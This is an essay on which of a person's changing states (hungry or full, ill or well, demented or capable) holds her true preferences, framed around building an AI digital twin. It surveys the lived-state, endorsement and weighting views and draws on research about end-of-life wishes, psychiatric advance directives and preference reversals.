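The lived-state view gives the answers from just after hospital more weight than a healthy person might expect, because people receive life-sustaining treatment when they are very ill. But the people who gave those answers were already at home, and were imagining a serious illness rather than living through one. Recovery also matters, because a patient who survives resuscitation and gets better may come to feel as these people did months later, when they again wanted more treatment.

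Other studies mostly show stability. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 59 studies that followed people's wishes over time. Only 24 had enough data to work out how many people kept the same preference, and in most of those a clear majority did. *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer* reports on 104 patients who chose between care to prolong life and care to keep them comfortable. When asked again a month later, 81 percent gave the same answer, a measure called test-retest agreement. The patients had split almost evenly, so random answers in the same proportions would have agreed about half the time.

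Over follow-ups of up to three months, 32 percent of the cancer patients changed their preference at least once, in no consistent direction. This suggests that worsening health didn't shift everyone's preferences the same way, though it could have shifted different people's preferences in different directions.

The newest review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), seems to point the other way. In 10 of 25 studies, at least half the patients changed their preferences. Murali and colleagues recommend preparing patients and families to decide when the time comes, rather than relying on wishes recorded earlier. But they also found that instability was associated with the number of times researchers asked, and some of this is because each extra interview gives patients another chance to change their answer. If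 each patient has a 10 percent chance of giving a different answer from one interview to the next, 10 percent will have changed after two interviews and about 41 percent after six, even though no one has become less stable. The review also links instability to health, emotional state and how well patients understand their prognosis, so the number of interviews is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

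Preferences that change while a person's state stays the same are a problem for the lived-state view. Many older people with advanced illness went back and forth about whether they would accept burdensome treatment, or risk living with an impairment, for a chance to avoid death. Changes in their health explained part of this, but people in stable health often went back and forth too. For them, knowing what state they will be in when they are treated isn't enough to know what they will want.

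Almost all of this evidence concerns stated preferences about particular treatments. Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, reviewed 40 studies and concluded that researchers had concentrated on specific therapies and neglected what matters most to older people. Someone may value her independence for decades but change her mind twice about a ventilator because she is unsure whether it would help her get home. An AI system trained on such answers to predict the wishes of unconscious patients would register the two changes of mind and could easily miss the value behind them.

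### Outcomes that last through many states

A snack lasts five minutes, so it makes sense to ask what state someone will be in when she eats it. But a birth, a course of treatment or a move to another city lasts through many states, and her preferences may differ between them.

The best reply available to a defender of the lived-state view is to count all of them. Kahneman and colleagues worked out how to do this for feelings. Write *f*(*t*) for how good or bad a person feels at time *t*, with zero for moments that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. The total experienced utility of an outcome is then

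*U* = ∫ *v*(*f*(*t*)) d*t*

where *v* converts the ratings into amounts that can be added up, and *v*(0) = 0. They proved that, given some technical assumptions, this formula follows from three conditions. Adding a neutral stretch of time changes nothing. Making a moment better never makes the whole worse. And replacing one part of an outcome with a better part always improves the whole.

For a birth, the calculation might work as follows, with invented numbers. Ten hours of labour at −6 an hour total −60, while ten hours with an epidural at −2 total −20, so the epidural prevents 40 units of suffering. Suppose the mother later feels disappointed, at −1 an hour, whenever she thinks about having had it. The epidural is still worth having unless she spends more than 40 hours on such thoughts. An hour a week would reach that total in about nine months. The answer depends on details that nobody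 has measured, and on whether −1 at home means the same as −1 in the delivery room. Kahneman and colleagues assume that the scale stays constant, but concede that this probably fails when situations differ radically.

The formula also doesn't account for order, so a life that gets steadily better is worth as much as the same moments in reverse. Some people find this hard to accept. Defenders of the formula usually reply that hope and dread are feelings too, and *f*(*t*) already includes them.

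Adding up wants is harder than adding up feelings. A woman might beg for anaesthesia during six hours of labour and then wish for forty years that she had managed without it. If each want counts in proportion to how long it lasts, the later wish far outweighs the earlier one, and the lived-state view would deny her pain relief. If only her wants during labour count, a defender of the view needs a reason to ignore the later wish. The view is therefore easier to defend when it counts feelings, but it is then less clearly about preferences. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin and the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed about a similar conflict in dementia, where a patient who is now content may have left earlier instructions to refuse treatment.

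### Votes, bequests and other outcomes nobody lives through

A woman leaves her savings to a wildlife trust, which receives the money after her death. She will be in no state when the outcome arrives, so the lived-state view can't be used to decide which of her preferences should count. A vote to fund a hospital in a town she will never visit raises a similar problem, since the hospital may never affect how she feels.

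One could reply that she does experience something, such as relief when she signs the will. But she would feel the same relief if her lawyer secretly lost it, and she plainly wants the trust to get the money. Another reply is to use whatever she prefers at the time of the outcome, whether or not she notices the outcome. This helps with the hospital, because someone could ask her opinion on the day it opens, but not with the will, which takes effect only after she dies.

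The best reply is to limit the view to outcomes that people live through. Kahneman and colleagues limit their own theory in a similar way. They apply it only where a separate value judgment makes experience a relevant standard, which they say covers some human outcomes but not all. The limit is reasonable, but it means that the lived-state view can't fully account for anyone's true preferences. A digital twin that followed it could choose snacks and perhaps pain relief, but would need another rule to answer an opinion poll.

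Without this limit, the theory has disturbing implications for end-of-life decisions. A patient deciding whether to refuse life-sustaining treatment would experience whatever the treatment brings, but would not experience being dead. If death adds nothing to the total, more life is worth having only if its good moments outweigh its bad ones. On this view, a dying man whose last three weeks would be slightly unpleasant overall would do better to refuse treatment, even if he badly wants to be at his daughter's wedding and would put up with far worse to get there. Kahneman and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and the limit lets them avoid it. Defenders of the lived-state view need the same limit.

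### Choices that create the person who approves of them

Suppose someone is deciding whether to take an addictive drug. If she takes it, she will later want it more than almost anything else. If what counts is her preferences when the outcome arrives, her future craving seems to justify her first dose. The same reasoning would support any choice that reliably makes a person glad to have made it.

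Experience is also a better guide than wants in the case of addiction. An addict may crave a drug that she hardly enjoys any more, and the craving is unpleasant. The formula counts the whole period, including the hours between doses, and gives next year's misery the same weight as tonight's pleasure. A day with one hour of pleasure and 23 hours of mild misery is good overall only if the pleasure is more than 23 times as intense as the misery. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that addicts who don't regret their addiction are ignoring duration, much like the people who chose the longer cold-water trial. They offer no data on addicts, so this is a guess, but it would explain how someone could sincerely approve of a mostly unpleasant life.

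The reply works for drugs that make people miserable, but not for an imaginary drug that leaves its users content for life, indifferent to their children and without regrets. A defender of the view must either accept that taking the drug would be good for a mother, which most parents would find horrifying, or say that her present love for her children counts against it, even though she won't feel that love afterwards. In the second case, the state in which she lives the outcome is no longer the only one that counts.

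The defender also cannot rule out every choice that changes what a person wants. People learn to like coffee and chilli peppers, and some come to love opera. Having a child changes what most parents care about, and few would say that their approval afterwards counts for nothing. One could allow only changes that the person would accept beforehand if she understood them. This seems to separate opera from the drug, but it leaves the decision to the person as she is before the change.

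## The view that people settle for themselves which state speaks for them

On the endorsement view, the employee decides whether her digital twin should give her calm answers or her hungry ones, so the builder doesn't have to work out which are better. She might want the twin to order snacks as she would after lunch, but to answer invitations as she would at five o'clock, because after lunch she agrees to parties she doesn't want to attend. She needn't choose the calmest state, or the one in which she will live with the result. Her choice is a second-order preference, a preference about which of one's preferences should guide one's actions.

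### Frankfurt's three addicts

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, argued that people differ from other animals in wanting to have, or not to have, certain desires. He imagined a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better, but doesn't want the craving to lead him to take the drug. Frankfurt thought the most important thing about a person is which desires she wants to act on, and he called these wishes "second-order volitions". An interviewer could easily confuse wanting to have a desire with wanting to act on it. Someone on a diet, for example, may be glad to have a good appetite but not want it to determine what she eats for lunch.

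Frankfurt then described three addicts with the same physical addiction, which none of them can resist. The unwilling addict hates his craving and always loses his struggle against it. He wants the drug and also wants to abstain, but he wants the desire to abstain to win. By taking sides, he makes that desire, in Frankfurt's words, "more truly his own". The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded. The "wanton" addict may plan carefully how to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants his desire for it to move him.

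All three take the drug, so a twin that learned only from their behaviour would be the same for each of them. On the endorsement view, it would represent the willing addict well and the unwilling one badly. The wanton hasn't endorsed anything, so the view gives no guidance about him.

Frankfurt was trying to explain free will, and he granted that both of the unwilling addict's desires are literally the addict's own. Calling the endorsed desire the addict's true preference is a further claim. Frankfurt also placed no limit on people's reasons for endorsing a desire, so they can do it capriciously, without moral judgment or serious thought.

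### Watson's objection

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) asked why a desire should have special authority just because it is about another desire. The unwilling addict's wish to be free of his craving is one more thing he wants, and he could be as indifferent to that wish as the wanton is to his cravings. Watson wrote that adding such wishes to the conflict would only "increase the number of contenders".

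Watson proposed that what matters is what the person judges to be good. His example is a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, even though he sees no good at all in doing so. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would say, when calm and not deceiving herself, define a good, fulfilling and defensible life. Second-order preferences usually follow from such judgments. Someone who thinks it best to finish her work will, for the same reasons, want her desire to work to be the one she acts on.

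Watson's account explains better than Frankfurt's why an endorsement should carry weight, but its reference to a cool moment brings him close to the calm view. He still gave appetite some role, pointing out that people value meals partly because they get hungry, and would feel a loss if tasteless capsules replaced both the food and the hunger.

Watson also noticed that some desires affect a person's judgment while they last, so that she thinks something is worth having only when she craves it. He contrasted this with believing, even when full, that it is worth eating when hungry. A builder could test for this difference by asking the employee after lunch whether a Mars bar is worth having when she is hungry. If she says yes, her five o'clock order agrees with her settled judgment. If she says no after lunch and yes at five, hunger may be influencing what she thinks is good as well as what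 she wants.

According to Metapsychology's review of Watson's collected essays, *Agency and Answerability*, Frankfurt later objected that Watson's view was too evaluative, because people don't always need to assess their desires. Watson came to distinguish what a person cares about from what she values. A man may still care about a brother who has cheated him, without judging that this is good for either of them. If the endorsement view counted only judgments about what is good, a digital twin of this man would leave out his concern for his brother.

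### Trusting fear or grief

The endorsement view differs most clearly from the calm view when someone wants a hot state to speak for them. A nurse who walks home after night shifts has learned to trust a sudden fear of a stranger. She knows she will feel silly once she is indoors, and that most of the men she crossed the road to avoid were harmless, but she still wants to act on the fear. A widower thinks he sees clearly what his wife meant to him only when he is grieving, and that the rest of the time he is just distracted. He therefore doesn't want a twin that answers as if he had got over her.

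The calm view can accommodate the nurse's case if a calm, informed adviser would agree that the false alarms are worth putting up with. The two views differ when the adviser disagrees with the person. Suppose the adviser would tell the widower to give his grief less weight, because the widower would be happier and would love his wife no less. On the calm view, the twin should follow the adviser. On the endorsement view, it should do so only if the widower accepts the advice. If the widower made his decision while grieving, the calm view also gives a reason to doubt it, but the endorsement view on its own does not.

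However, endorsing a state doesn't make the beliefs that come with it true. If the nurse's fear turns out to depend on a stranger's skin colour rather than his behaviour, it is a bad guide to danger even though she endorses it. A sensible defender of the endorsement view would tell her so and then ask whether she still endorses it.

### Ulysses and psychiatric advance directives

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. As *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* retells the story, he orders his crew to plug their ears with beeswax, tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas for release until the ship has passed. He chooses to enter the hot state so that he can enjoy the song, but decides beforehand that his orders in that state won't count.

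Ulysses's decision is unusually easy because he knows what the song will do, the danger is certain, and the effect will end when the ship moves on. Psychiatric patients who make similar arrangements have much less certainty.

Psychiatric patients can also write advance directives while they are well. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* describes a stronger kind, the self-binding directive, in which the patient consents in advance to involuntary admission or treatment and can't revoke that consent during the kind of crisis it was meant for. People with bipolar disorder are obvious candidates because they have episodes of depression and of mania, a state of extreme energy and elation, and usually recover in between.

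The largest survey on the subject is by Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*. In late 2017 they asked people with the disorder, through a British charity's mailing list, whether a person's advance care plan should be respected "even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness". Of the 932 who completed the survey, 77 percent thought this was a good idea, 13 percent were neutral and 10 percent were against. The researchers analysed the reasons given by 565 of them. Among the 463 supporters in this group, 89 percent said that illness distorts their thinking.

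The 77 percent figure may overstate support. Fewer than 6 percent of the people on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, and the question began with the claim that some people think such a statement is a good idea. It also didn't mention compulsory treatment, so some respondents may have been thinking of plans to refuse treatment. But many respondents had experienced severe illness themselves. Of those who gave reasons, 62 percent had been in hospital for their mental health and 34 percent had been detained.

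Most supporters said that they think better when they are well, a reason that a defender of the calm view would also give. Under the endorsement view, though, people who disagree can decide differently for themselves. Of the 65 opponents who gave reasons, 26 said that their thinking during illness is valid. One respondent reported being "happy, productive" during mania and doing far more damage when depressed, and didn't want hospital treatment for the mania. A builder who assumed that all patients disown their manic answers would misrepresent this respondent.

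Dutch law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008. In *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven patients who had one, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. Most of the patients and professionals named greater autonomy as the main benefit. One patient explained that without the directive, doctors would have to wait until the patient became dangerous, and that this patient's illness never reached that level. The people interviewed rarely raised philosophers' objections, such as the lack of room for a change of mind. However, all the patients had directives and were found through professionals who worked with them, so the sample was unlikely to include anyone who had refused a directive or given one up in anger. Few Dutch patients have completed one, probably partly because the legal procedures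 are complicated and many patients and professionals don't know the option exists.

England and Wales have chosen a weaker arrangement. The *Mental Health Act 2025* provides for "advance choice documents", in which a person records her decisions, wishes and feelings about future psychiatric care while she has capacity. Having capacity roughly means being able to understand and weigh the relevant information. The document applies only to matters on which she later lacks capacity, and doctors must then consider both it and her present wishes.

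A valid advance refusal of medication has more force. Outside urgent cases, doctors who want to override it for a detained patient need a "compelling reason" and a certificate from an independent doctor. They have a compelling reason if no appropriate alternative exists, or if the patient has refused all the alternatives too. A patient who refuses every available drug in advance may therefore still receive one. The Act received Royal Assent on 18 December 2025, but *Legislation. Mental Health Act 2025* lists only a few technical sections as taking effect that day. In July 2026, Dalley, Woods and Crackett told charities in *Preparing for the Mental Health Act 2025* to expect the reforms in phases over ten years.

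Other countries set different limits on advance directives. According to *Who Decides?* (Albarzani, Rios-Landeo and colleagues, 2026), Ireland's Mental Health Bill 2024 makes them binding unless the High Court intervenes. Swiss doctors have had to follow them since 2013, but *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* notes an exception where there is reasonable doubt that the directive reflects the patient's free will or current wishes. That exception gives the patient's current wishes some influence even after she has tried to bind herself in advance.

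### Dworkin and Dresser on Margo

A patient with bipolar disorder usually recovers and can then say whether she is glad that doctors followed her directive, but a patient with dementia will not recover. In 1991 Andrew Firlik, then a medical student, described a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom he called Margo. She enjoyed mystery novels, although she seemed to open them at random, and she painted much the same picture day after day. He thought she was one of the happiest people he had known.

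Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's, in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He imagined that years earlier, with full capacity, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness once she had Alzheimer's, and that she now had pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure. He concluded that the doctors should respect the document and let her die.

Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, such as comfort and enjoyment, from critical interests, which concern whether a person's life as a whole goes well by her own standards. Margo's experiential interests favour the antibiotics, so his conclusion depends on three other premises. The first is that Margo can no longer form a view of her life as a whole. If she could, her contentment might amount to a change of mind, which Dworkin accepted in a capable person. The second is that a decision made with capacity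 stands until the person, with capacity, withdraws it. This gives the old document its authority, but it shows only that the doctors should obey the document, which might still be bad for Margo. To argue that obeying it is good for her, Dworkin needed the third premise, that critical interests survive when the person has forgotten them. People accept something similar about bequests.

Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that doctors should attend to the patient in front of them, who can still have good or bad experiences. She argued that people who sign such documents often know little about dementia. Margo may have expected misery and never imagined being happy, and by the time she could find out, she could no longer revise the document. This weakens the claim that her decision should stand. Dresser also doubted that most people care about the overall shape of their lives as much as Dworkin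 supposed. If Margo didn't, the appeal to her critical interests is weak.

Dresser also raised a more radical possibility, that the woman who signed the document and the woman with pneumonia are different people. On some theories of personal identity, severe dementia breaks enough psychological connections to make this true. That would defeat Dworkin's argument, because nobody can refuse antibiotics on behalf of a stranger. But it is hard to accept this view for medical decisions and reject it for everything else. If Margo is a different person, it isn't clear why she may live on the earlier woman's savings.

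The endorsement view seems to favour Dworkin, since only the earlier Margo decided which of her states should count. But this assumes, as Dworkin does, that she can no longer make such a decision. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things after they have lost the ability to see their lives as a whole. They think some of their wants are worth having, and feel they have let themselves down when they fail to act on them. If Margo values her painting in this way, both the earlier and the present Margo have a view about what matters, and anyone who holds the endorsement view needs a way to choose between them.

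### Endorsements also come from a state

The same difficulty arises in much less tragic cases, because people always make these decisions in some state. If the employee says after lunch that the twin should ignore her hungry answers, someone can ask why her full self gets to decide.

Frankfurt saw that a person could keep asking whether she endorses her endorsement, and whether she endorses that. He replied that a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels and leaves nothing further to ask. Watson thought it was arbitrary to stop there. *Desires and Beliefs* (Smith and Sayre-McCord, 2014) cites a 1987 essay by Frankfurt as a further development of the idea. In that essay, he compared the commitment to checking a sum. Someone who has checked a sum twice can reasonably stop because she expects another check to give the same result. This is a better answer, but it works less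 well for preferences that change with state. A sum doesn't depend on whether the person checking it is hungry, but the employee's decision might. If she has confirmed it three times, each time after lunch, she still can't assume she would confirm it when hungry.

One survey respondent described a much more serious conflict. When this person becomes ill, suicidal plans return, and "I am convinced they are my true desires". When well, the person wants nobody to listen to those plans. In each state the person endorses the preferences they have at the time, and asking whether they stand by that endorsement would presumably produce the same two answers.

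One solution is to look for endorsements that hold in both states. Many people with a phobia would rather it didn't control them, even while they are frightened, and an employee who is hungry at five o'clock may still agree, with some regret, that her lunchtime order should stand. The policy expert whom van Melle and colleagues interviewed said that for some patients, having a directive was enough to keep them in treatment voluntarily. That is only one person's impression, but it suggests that some patients continue to accept their earlier decision as they become ill. A builder can test for such agreement by asking the same question in both states, and for ordinary hunger this may be enough.

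This view doesn't help the respondent who endorses whichever of two states they are in. Watson argued that nobody can reject all her values at once, because she can only reject some of them on the basis of others. This shows that the questioning has to stop somewhere, but not which set of values it should stop at when a person has two. He suspected that someone with a severe enough split has no standpoint at all. The law usually decides between the two states by asking in which one the person has the capacity to make decisions. That is a reasonable rule, and most of the survey's respondents seemed to assume it, but its justification is that people decide better when they can weigh information. That reason comes from the calm view, and it applies whether or not the patient agrees with it.

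People may also endorse a preference because they would be ashamed not to. The employee might tell the builder to use her lunchtime answers because she is embarrassed to ask for chocolate. Watson allowed for this problem by separating values from the effects of upbringing. Someone raised to believe that divorce is wicked may feel guilty about leaving a marriage even though she sees no reason to stay. She would describe her guilt in moral language, and an interviewer could easily record it as a value. Gergel and colleagues noticed that some supporters of self-binding described their ill selves in harsh, even stigmatising, words, possibly to distance themselves from that state. Shame is another possible explanation, and their answers don't show which is right.

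A builder can reduce the problem by asking in private, or by asking whether the employee would still want the fruit if nobody ever found out. If she wouldn't, her endorsement looks doubtful. But some people approve of their shame. A father who is glad that shame stops him from shouting at his children wants it to keep influencing him. A builder who discards an endorsement because it seems insincere also takes back a decision that the view was supposed to leave to the person. It would be more consistent to tell the employee about the discrepancy and ask what she wants to do.

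Sometimes people have no view about which state speaks for them. Frankfurt allowed that adults often have no preference about which of their desires they act on, and most people have probably never considered whether the preferences they have when hungry should decide which snacks they buy. If the builder of a digital twin asks, they will usually give an answer, but they may have made it up on the spot and may give a different one next week.

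## The view that no single state holds a person's true values

When the builder of a digital twin asks people which of their states it should represent, they may invent an answer. If so, they may invent many of their other preferences too. Some defenders of the view that no single state holds a person's true values think there is often no earlier preference for a researcher to find. Others accept that a person has definite preferences both when hungry and when full, but deny that either set is the true one. To handle the two sets, some of them keep only the rankings that appear in both, and others give each set a weight.

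### Preferences people build while answering

Slovic (1995) argues in *The Construction of Preference* that people often construct their preferences while answering a question instead of looking them up. He borrows a joke about three baseball umpires to illustrate this. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic compares constructed preferences to the third umpire's pitches.

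His main evidence comes from bets. At a casino in Las Vegas, he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered gamblers a choice between a likely small win (11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips, 1 in 12 of losing 24) and an unlikely large one (2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips, 10 in 12 of losing 5). Both bets gain 9 chips on average, and the gamblers chose them about equally often. But when they named their lowest selling price for each bet, they asked more for the unlikely win about 88 percent of the time. Even among those who had chosen the likely win, 87 percent asked more for the other bet.

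The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit this result with an experiment designed to address thirteen possible objections, including the worry that people behave unusually around psychologists, but they still found the reversals. Slovic argues that naming a price draws attention to the prizes, because both are amounts of money, while choosing draws attention to the odds. When he and his colleagues replaced the cash with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent.

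The gap was much larger in a study of road safety. When people chose between two programmes, 67 percent picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the figure that would make the two equally attractive. From these answers, the researchers inferred that only 4 percent preferred the programme that saved more lives.

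These people presumably cared about both lives and money however the researchers asked, but they seem to have lacked a fixed rate for exchanging one for the other. This suggests a moderate version of the view, in which people can have lasting values but no settled preference between options that trade one value against another. Since this can happen without any change in hunger or mood, a calm interview doesn't prevent it. The blurb of Lichtenstein and Slovic's collection, also called *The Construction of Preference* (2006), suggests that people sometimes build preferences from whatever cues are available, including misleading ones.

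Slovic limits the claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as surgery, jobs and homes. An employee who has eaten hundreds of apples and Mars bars probably doesn't need to work out what she thinks of them, but she is more likely to need to when the choice is about a ventilator. Preference reversals also disappeared in some market experiments, where people repeated the task, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. Perhaps practice helped them find out what they wanted, or perhaps they just learned to be consistent to avoid the penalties.

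Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, then returned to their starting point, after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. They suggest that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand. But the return to earlier preferences is hard to reconcile with the idea that people have no underlying preferences.

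### The "inner rational agent"

Many economists treat such inconsistent choices as mistakes. They try to work out what a person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control, and count that as her real preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach assumes a rational agent inside each person, trapped in a shell of faulty psychology. The economists they criticise don't explain how this inner agent thinks, or why its preferences would be consistent.

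One of their examples is the Amsterdam snack experiment. They agree that being hungry this afternoon is no good reason to order a different snack for the same time next week. In that sense, someone who would order a Mars bar when hungry but an apple when full, for the same delivery, is being irrational. But that doesn't show which order is the mistake.

They support this with a thought experiment. In a cafeteria, Joe takes cream cake or fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him. Those facts may not settle which is better overall, and if they don't, he makes no error by following his inclination to take the more prominent one. If rationality required him to rank every pair of options, he would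 have to rank these two arbitrarily, and there would be no reason to think Joe had held that preference all along.

SuperReasoner reasons perfectly, but he would still get hungry. Someone building his digital twin would therefore have to choose whether to interview him when he is hungry or after he has eaten.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If a customer picks a more expensive energy tariff for an identical product because the prices are confusing, it is reasonable to call her choice a mistake. Railton's Lonnie, who craves milk while dehydrated, is a similar case, because a fact about his body shows what is wrong with his choice. The calm view is harder to defend when a person knows all the facts and still prefers one option when hungry and the other when full.

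The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whom Infante and colleagues had criticised, responded, and in *'On the Econ within'* (2016) they acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they were attacking. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without assuming an inner agent. Its defence relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on how she would reason, so it assumes less about human psychology. But the employee's orders would fit together equally well if she always took the apple or always took the Mars bar, so a builder would need a further reason to choose between them.

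### Rankings that hold in every state

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a way to use inconsistent choices without first deciding which of them are mistakes. They describe each choice by its menu and by an "ancillary condition", a circumstance that may affect the choice but that an outside planner treats as irrelevant to how good the options are. They then define a ranking, written *x* P\* *y*:

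*x* P\* *y* if and only if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, under any of the conditions considered.

Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger at the time of eating as part of the outcome, so they don't count hunger in general as an ancillary condition. In the Amsterdam study, the hunger people felt when ordering could count as one.

Suppose, then, that the employee is ordering for five o'clock next Tuesday, when she will be hungry. Her orders are as follows:

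| Menu | Order when hungry | Order when full |
|---|---|---|
| Bar or nuts | Bar | Bar |
| Bar or apple | Bar | Apple |
| Nuts or apple | Nuts | Apple |
| Bar, nuts or apple | Bar | Apple |

When she orders hungry, she ranks the bar above the nuts and the nuts above the apple. When she orders full, she ranks the apple above the bar and the bar above the nuts. P\* ranks only one of the three pairs, the bar above the nuts, because she never takes the nuts when she could have the bar. A twin that followed P\* would never order the nuts when all three snacks were available. It would have no basis for choosing between the bar and the apple, which is where a user would most want help.

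The six snacks on the Amsterdam menu make 15 pairs. If hunger put all four unhealthy snacks above both kinds of fruit, fullness did the reverse, and nothing else changed, 8 of the 15 rankings would be lost. Adding more states can't restore a lost ranking and may remove others. P\* is also fragile because "never" allows no exceptions. Someone who always prefers the bar to the nuts, but gives a careless answer 5 percent of the time, has only about a 36 percent chance of keeping that ranking after 20 questions about them.

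These losses arise because P\* never overrules a choice the employee makes in any of the states considered. If she picks an option from a menu in one of those states, P\* ranks nothing else on that menu above it. Bernheim and Rangel proved that no other ranking with this property can distinguish more pairs. A builder who wants more guidance has to give some of the employee's choices less authority than others.

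Bernheim and Rangel also explain why a person's choices can't settle which of them should count. Suppose she would choose one thing in advance and another when the time comes. Some people will trust the advance choice because she makes it at a distance from temptation, while others will trust the later one because they think a person appreciates a reward properly only in the moment. This is more or less the dispute between the calm view and the lived-state view, and her pattern of choices is the same whichever view is right. Bernheim and Rangel argue that asking her which choice should count doesn't help, because she has to answer in advance, so her answer is another choice made at a distance. Defenders of the endorsement view would reply that a decision about which of her choices should count is more than just another choice.

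Bernheim and Rangel let a planner discard a choice if there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood her options. For example, an American visitor to Britain who looks left and steps into traffic coming from the right has not chosen to be hit. They would also discard choices that addicts make near drug-related cues, citing evidence that such cues disrupt the brain's system for predicting rewards.

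If a builder could discard the orders the employee placed while hungry, all three rankings from the orders she placed while full would stand. But she knows what a Mars bar is when she is hungry, so this test gives no reason to discard those orders. It might give a reason to discard choices made in panic. Infante and colleagues regard discarding choices as close to purification, and they call the criterion "rather unhelpful" when no choices are discarded. That seems fair when the states disagree about most things, but P\* is useful for finding out how much they disagree about.

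### Weighing the states

If the employee maximises a utility function in each state, and the builder considers every menu in every state, then *x* P\* *y* exactly when *x* has higher utility than *y* in every state. A single state where this fails is enough to block the ranking. The alternative is to let the rankings in some states override those in others.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes his struggle over whether to adopt a child. He knew that parenthood might lead him to care more about time with a child than about time with friends, so his present values and his values as a parent might favour different decisions. *Choosing for Changing Selves I* recommends that he treat himself as a collective of selves with different values. Under Pettigrew's rule, a person uses her present beliefs about what is likely to happen, but evaluates the outcomes by a weighted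 average of the utilities that her past, present and future selves assign to them.

Most of his examples involve changes that last for years, such as those that follow a new career. He notes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021) that changes in what people value or want can also be short-lived, so the rule can be tried on hunger, even if an appetite before dinner is hardly a change in values. Suppose the employee rates the three snacks for next Tuesday's delivery out of ten, once when hungry and once when full:

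| | Rating when hungry | Rating when full | Average with 25% weight on hungry | Average with 50% weight on hungry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar | 10 | 3 | 4.75 | 6.5 |
| Nuts | 7 | 2 | 3.25 | 4.5 |
| Apple | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | 5 |

If *w* is the weight on her hungry ratings, the bar scores 3 + 7*w* and the apple scores 6 − 2*w*, so the bar scores higher whenever *w* is more than one third. Suppose she is hungry for four of her sixteen waking hours. With the same ratings, the twin orders the apple if the builder weights each state by how long it lasts, and the bar if the builder weights the two states equally.

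The rival views correspond to different choices of weights. A builder who puts all the weight on the ratings the person gave when full is applying a crude version of the calm view. Putting it all on the ratings she gave when hungry applies the lived-state view, because she will be hungry at five o'clock. If she sets the weights herself, the result follows the endorsement view. Averaging therefore doesn't end the disagreement, but it requires the builder to state a position as a number. Pettigrew devotes the second part of his book to setting the weights.

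The scale matters as well as the weights. A 10 from someone who is hungry may not mean the same as a 10 from someone who is full. The Zero-One Rule, one method Pettigrew considers, sets each self's worst option at 0 and its best at 1. The bar then scores 1 when she is hungry and 0.25 when she is full, while the apple scores 0 and 1. The bar now needs a weight of more than three sevenths to win, so at a weight of 0.4 the bar wins on the original ratings but the apple wins on the rescaled ones. The rule also treats her two preferences as equally strong even if she is desperate for the bar when hungry and barely cares when full.

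Weighting states by how long they last seems harmless for snacks but not for illness. The survey respondent with bipolar disorder endorsed suicidal plans only when ill, and a time-weighted average would give those plans more weight the longer the illness lasted. That is surely wrong, because a longer illness is a reason to try harder to treat it. A defender of averaging can give the ill state little or no weight, but the obvious reason for doing so, that illness distorts judgment, again comes from the calm view.

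### Judging another person's true self

Pettigrew has also applied his account to decisions about other people, such as whether to nudge someone towards a choice that will change her values and so lead her to approve of the nudge. Experiments suggest that which state seems to show the real person depends heavily on the observer. This matters when a builder sets the weights for someone else, because the builder may be tempted to give most of the weight to that state.

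Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that observers were more likely to see someone's true self in behaviour they considered morally good, and their own values affected which behaviour that was. In one case from this research, a man is attracted to other men but believes that homosexuality is wrong. Liberals were more likely to attribute the attraction to his true self, and conservatives were more likely to attribute the belief. Choosing between his desire and his reflective conviction resembles the choice a digital twin's builder might face between hungry and calm answers. The observers didn't consistently favour feeling or reflection, and tended to pick whichever they approved of.

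Lee and Feldman repeated two of the studies for *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (2025) and found the same pattern. On one measure, the moral difference accounted for roughly 20% of the variation in answers, compared with 39% in the original study, according to *Value Judgments and the True Self*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications. Peer Community In, which reviewed the replication, reports that the political result held for both liberals and conservatives, and that judgments about the true self also tended to follow social norms.

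The same bias seems to affect judgments about values. In *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) studied why people's moral opinions influence what they think another person values, and whether they think that person is happy or weak-willed. They attribute this influence to people's assumption that everyone has a good true self.

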